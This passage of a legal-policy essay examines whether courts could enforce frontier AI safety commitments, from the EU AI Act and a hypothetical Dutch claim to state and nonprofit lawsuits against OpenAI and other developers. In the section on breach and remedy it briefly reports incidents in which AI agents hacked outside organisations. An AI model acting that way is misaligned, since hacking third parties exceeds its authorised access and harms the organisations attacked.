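The Council of Europe's AI convention adds little basis for enforcing a frontier AI promise. Stoyanova (2025), a legal scholar at Lund University, reviewed the negotiating documents and found that governments had weakened the convention's protections during the talks. One clause requires parties to assess whether a "moratorium or ban" is needed, but only for uses of AI that they themselves consider incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

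### Breach and remedy

The Dutch state's best defence is the EU's AI Act, under which the European Commission already supervises the developers of the most powerful models. The act also largely prevents member states from adding their own restrictions on AI. The state can therefore argue that it has acted through the EU, and that a Dutch threshold for developers might be unlawful.

The association would have to look for gaps in what the act covers. Bot Mutiny, citing Euronews, reports that legal experts dispute whether the act covers the incidents in which agents hacked outside organisations. One likely reason is that the act excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market. The Dutch government also remains responsible for matters such as emergency planning and national security. If it had no plan for an AI-driven attack on hospitals or water supplies, the association could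 show a breach that doesn't involve the Commission.

An association could avoid the problem with EU law by suing Britain or Switzerland, which also endorsed the Seoul statement and have more freedom to regulate frontier AI. But suing there would be harder, because British law limits human rights claims to victims and Swiss courts refused to hear the KlimaSeniorinnen's case.

A Dutch court that found a breach could order the State to assess the danger to essential services, publish its findings and adopt a plan by a fixed date. The Bonaire order and *Cannavacciuolo* are precedents for this. The State would argue that parliament should decide how to spend money on security, but an order to investigate and plan leaves most of that choice to parliament. An order to adopt a particular threshold would almost certainly fail, since the judges would have to invent the number and might also exceed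 what EU law allows. Even a claim limited to investigation and planning could easily fail, because the AI Act gives the Netherlands a much better record to defend than Switzerland had.

### A statute, a consultation or a postponed rule

A claimant who can rely on a statute avoids most of these difficulties. South Korea's AI Basic Act requires the government to produce a national AI plan every three years. To decide whether the government had complied, a judge would only need to read the act and check whether the plan existed. Deciding who could sue would be harder, because AI law has no equivalent of the special access to courts that German environmental associations have.

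Some statutes can turn a developer's own policy into a duty. Since January 2026, a California law on frontier AI has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They may change the framework if they publish the new version with their reasons. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. This is the closest parallel in frontier AI to a statutory climate target, because the legislature makes the company's own commitments binding.

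Developers can also challenge such laws in court. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is arguing in court that another Californian law, which requires summaries of training data, violates the company's right to free speech. An appeal ruling in its favour could endanger other disclosure rules.

British courts could fairly easily enforce a promise to consult the public before abandoning the frontier AI bill, as the nuclear power case showed. Ministers could still drop the bill after consulting.

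The reasoning in *Neubauer* applies least well to AI, because AI laws contain neither a long-term goal nor a limited budget that delay uses up. A developer publishing its model's weights, the numbers that make it work, is the nearest parallel to an irreversible emission, because nobody can recall the weights once others have copied them. But delay doesn't necessarily make later AI rules harsher, since researchers may find better safeguards in the meantime.

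### Suing developers over their own words

Claimants are already using what developers have said about safety against them. The main lawsuits differ in what they ask for.

| Claimant | Defendant | Main argument | Order sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii resident, 2025 | OpenAI | It has not met safety standards it called for itself | No deployment in Hawaii until it does |
| Florida, June 2026 | OpenAI | It misrepresented ChatGPT's safety | No new models without outside oversight |
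| Eight other states, October 2026 | OpenAI | It marketed ChatGPT as safe while exposing vulnerable users to harm | Penalties; no self-improving models unless aligned with human values |
| Four nonprofits, November 2026 | Five developers | Their development of advanced AI is an unlawful business practice | No model more capable than the company's best current one |

The Hawaii claim comes closest to enforcing a promise. In Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, the claimant complains that OpenAI abandoned a commitment to spend 20 percent of its computing resources on safety research. OpenAI first responded that regulating AI is a "political question" for Congress and the president, which is the American version of the separation of powers objection.

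The Florida Attorney General sued under the state's deceptive trade practices law. Eight other attorneys general each filed in their own state's courts on 14 October, according to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026). These suits mostly concern harm to children and other vulnerable users, but the same kind of law could apply to a frontier safety policy.

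Suppose a developer's website states that outside experts test every model before release, and the company then releases one without that test. The claimant has a good case because the statement is false and a court can check it. The claim is much weaker if the company first announces that it will no longer use outside testers. Anthropic made this kind of public change when it removed its pledge to pause. A broken promise about the future is harder to challenge, because the claimant may have to show that the company had no reasonable basis for the promise when it made it. Santos defended its net-zero plan by arguing that it had such a basis.

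The usual remedy for a misleading statement is a correction or a penalty. Florida has asked for outside oversight, which goes considerably further, and Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that the request was still pending in mid-November. After Florida made the request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models. The pause is weak evidence that the lawsuit worked, because the company was also dealing with the security incidents.

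The nonprofits, who ask for the most, rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets claimants challenge a business practice because it breaks some other law. LawAI, a legal research institute, expects California to use the same law to enforce its statute on training data, which has no enforcement clause. The nonprofits argue that developers are creating a public nuisance and violating California's policy of promoting safe frontier AI. They base their standing on having diverted resources from other work, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. They also cite a state law that prevents developers from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

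The freeze the plaintiffs want doesn't require a court to set a numerical limit, because each company's best current model becomes the limit. But a judge would still have to decide what "more capable" means when a new model is better at some tasks and worse at others. The freeze would also block a new model that is both safer and more capable. Because it would not bind Chinese developers or anyone else outside the case, the defendants can use the argument that helped Shell, that competitors would supply whatever the restricted company did not.

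Slowing down voluntarily carries legal risk too. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that subscribers sued the four companies in September, after the companies' leaders publicly supported slower development. They say this support was an illegal agreement that makes their subscriptions less valuable. A developer can avoid this problem by promising only things it can do alone.

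### Whether courts are fast enough

Urgenda filed its claim in November 2013 and won its final judgment in December 2019. An AI claim filed in December 2020 that took as long would be ending now. It would have been about GPT-3, since ChatGPT did not appear until late 2022.

*Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI* (Wilf-Townsend, 2026) argues that delay also influences who wins, because judges become less willing to declare a practice unlawful as more money and more businesses come to depend on it. The paper cites the New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, which began in 2023 and had over 1,300 docket entries by May 2026 with no end in sight. In just the first three months of 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue roughly doubled to nearly $20 billion. Wilf-Townsend would rather have lawmakers rely on regulators, clear liability rules and independent auditors,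 or change court procedure to speed cases up.

His argument is convincing for a lawsuit like the nonprofits', which would disrupt a huge industry and raises difficult factual disputes. It applies less to a claim that a government has no plan, because such a case needs few witnesses and little evidence from companies, and nobody has made billion-dollar investments that depend on the government having no plan. Urgenda also won its first order after 19 months, and the State's appeals took up most of the six years.

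Courts can act faster. Wilf-Townsend notes that a federal judge quickly blocked the US Defense Department from labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk. Dutch judges can also order urgent measures in summary proceedings, often within weeks. But a claimant seeking an interim order usually has to show a strong case and urgent harm. Anthropic could point to a government decision directed at it, while the association in the Dutch example could point only to a general danger and a disputed duty.

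A court is therefore more likely to grant an interim order for a small request, such as making a developer preserve its records of an incident or making a ministry disclose whether it has an emergency plan. A temporary freeze on new models would be much harder to obtain, because a few months' delay could make a developer lose its lead and the judge would have to impose the freeze before hearing most of the evidence.

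Delay is also less of a problem for orders about procedure. An order requiring the government to reassess AI risks every six months would still be useful after several new generations of models, while a limit based on a 2026 test could be obsolete before the first appeal.
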